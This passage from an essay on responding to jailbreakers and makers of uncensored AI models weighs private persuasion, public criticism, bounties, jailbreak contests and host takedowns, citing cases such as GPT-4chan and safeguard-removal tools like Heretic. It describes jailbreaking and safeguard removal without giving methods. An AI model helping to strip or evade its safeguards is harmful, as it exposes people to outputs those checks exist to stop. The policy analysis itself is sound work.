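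Leahy agreed that the decision was "mostly symbolic". He said learning of the failure at first made him more inclined to publish, since a weak model posed little danger. But he held the model back to show good faith, so that cooperation would already be normal when somebody succeeded.

Leahy may have cared about both the principle and his standing. If so, the conversations worked partly because they let him gain respect by holding back, and critics could offer other developers the same opportunity. But Leahy had publicly asked people to change his mind, and he gave up very little. It would be much harder to persuade someone who has a working model and an admiring audience and hasn't asked for anyone's opinion.

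### Condemning the act or the person

Leahy's critics could discuss his plan without calling him a bad person. Geoffrey Miller wants to stigmatise the people who build AI. In the LessWrong argument with him, most participants agreed that the work was wrong but disagreed about what to call the workers. One participant thought it acceptable to tell someone that his work was evil, or that he would be responsible for killing everyone if he ignored expert warnings, but not to call him a creep or an evil person. The participant retold a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prays for some local hooligans to die, and his wife tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead.

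That rule restricts what a critic may condemn but still permits very harsh criticism, and the participant made exceptions for anyone who, after reflection, endorsed human extinction. Another participant worried about mistakes. A false statement about a model is easier to correct than a false claim that someone is evil, because the critic has encouraged others to shun that person and can't put that right just by saying "oops".

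Miller thought high salaries made the wrongdoing personal, because companies were paying people enough that they would ignore their doubts. This hardly applies to hobbyists who give their models away. Miller would let people redeem themselves, but only after intense shame and ostracism, whereas Braithwaite wanted critics to show respect throughout. Months of ostracism could weaken the ties that would make someone want to return.

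Nobody has tested whether AI developers respond better when critics condemn only the act and not the person. The statement about GPT-4chan condemned Kilcher's "actions", and he kept working on AI, but no comparable letter attacked him as a person, so his case can't show whether the wording mattered. A developer who has spent months on a model may not notice the distinction anyway.

Humour is not a reliable way to soften criticism either. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), 190 Americans who were not fully vaccinated against COVID-19 read a post that seemed to come from a government health agency. Some versions joked that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found the post funnier showed less reactance, but the joke also had a separate effect, nearly twice as large, that increased reactance regardless of how funny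 people found the post. The joke did not make a forceful order feel less threatening. It was also fairly gentle, and ridiculing a model maker could easily provoke a worse reaction.

### Paying and praising jailbreakers

Companies can also reward jailbreakers for using their skill harmlessly. Braithwaite similarly suggests prizes for firms that find better ways to comply with the law. Rewards suit jailbreakers because many of those interviewed by Inie and colleagues enjoyed the puzzle and wanted credit for solving it. They can have the puzzle and the credit without giving anyone a working method for causing harm.

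Thousands of people have taken part in organized tests of AI models. In August 2023 more than 2,200 people tested chatbots from several companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. HackAPrompt, an online competition held the same year, attracted about 2,800 people, who made more than 600,000 attempts to trick language models. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard on its Claude model. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, four passed all eight levels, and the company paid the winners $55,000 in total.

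That comes to about $15 for each hour participants spent, and most of them got nothing. Anthropic opened the challenge without prizes and added them two days later. A contest lets a company buy a lot of expert work cheaply, so it is reasonable to complain that contests underpay, even though many people would have done the work for fun.

Jailbreakers who object to refusals have a further reason to avoid bounty programs, because each report helps the company refuse more reliably. They may also see a bounty as an attempt to buy off the company's critics. If a program forbids finders to discuss their jailbreaks, they earn money but lose the credit. The company would preserve more of that credit by naming them publicly and letting them describe the method once it has fixed the weakness.

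High participation doesn't show that bounties prevent harm. Entrants may be people who would never have posted a dangerous jailbreak, and someone can sell one method and publish another. Prizes may also teach newcomers to jailbreak. To test whether bounties reduce dangerous posts, a company could offer them to a random selection of active jailbreakers and compare what they and the others later posted.

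Bounties for jailbreaks offer much less to makers of uncensored models, who mostly want the models themselves. A prize for safeguards that survive tools such as Heretic might suit their skills better. Someone who can remove a safeguard should have some idea of how to strengthen it, though makers who regard safeguards as censorship would probably refuse to take part.

### Choosing how to respond to a release

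Braithwaite (2018), in *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, advises authorities to begin with conversation and move slowly towards punishment if conversation fails. He says severe penalties should stay in the background, because direct threats make people more defiant. He also thinks coercion usually provokes more resistance than compliance unless it is severe. He bases that claim loosely on reactance experiments, which give much better evidence about anger than about behaviour.

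Braithwaite's method is also slow. It gives an offender several chances, but nobody can fully withdraw a model once it is published. GPT-4chan had about 70% of its eventual downloads within three days of Kilcher's video, so a critic who gave him three days to reply would have been too late to prevent most of them. Braithwaite does let authorities skip the early steps in an emergency.

Silence makes the most sense when a model is obscure and no more dangerous than those already available. It denies a maker who wants attention the sort of publicity that helped little-known writers whose books were banned. But if critics always keep quiet, hosts and other developers may conclude that nobody objects. Silence also does nothing about a model people already want.

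A private message lets a developer change plans without appearing to surrender. It is most useful before publication, as in Leahy's case. But the critic has to know about the plan and be able to reach the developer. The developer can also ignore the message or post it online as a trophy. Because the exchange is private, other developers learn nothing from it if it succeeds.

The maker might listen more readily to someone from his own community. Sherman's emphasis on ties and Terman's work on allies support this, although neither studied software developers. A fellow maker can judge the work and is harder to accuse of wanting to control AI, but he may not want to risk a friendship or his own standing. The UN results suggest that even a friend should ask for something modest, such as a clear warning or a delay for testing.

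Public condemnation is easier to justify when it is mainly meant to influence hosts, employers and other developers. It helped persuade Hugging Face to restrict GPT-4chan. The danger of making defiance prestigious is greatest when critics attack a named hobbyist. Hartford's supporters, for example, rallied when they thought someone was trying to get him fired. Specific criticism of the release gives supporters less to rally against, and the maker may be able to address it without humiliation, as Mistral did by adding a notice about its model.

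Asking the host to remove a release has the best evidence of changing behavior, mostly from Reddit's bans and the police action against booters. But people can keep copies, as they did with WizardLM 2, and a removal can provoke someone who would have ignored a letter. Hosts could make removals seem fairer by publishing clear rules, giving reasons and hearing appeals. Hugging Face gave no reasons for its uneven treatment of altered GLM-5.3 models.

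A host could also pause downloads for a few days while somebody contacts the maker privately. That would give the two of them time to talk before the model spread much further. The maker might still see the pause as a punishment, and anyone who had already downloaded the model could post a copy elsewhere.
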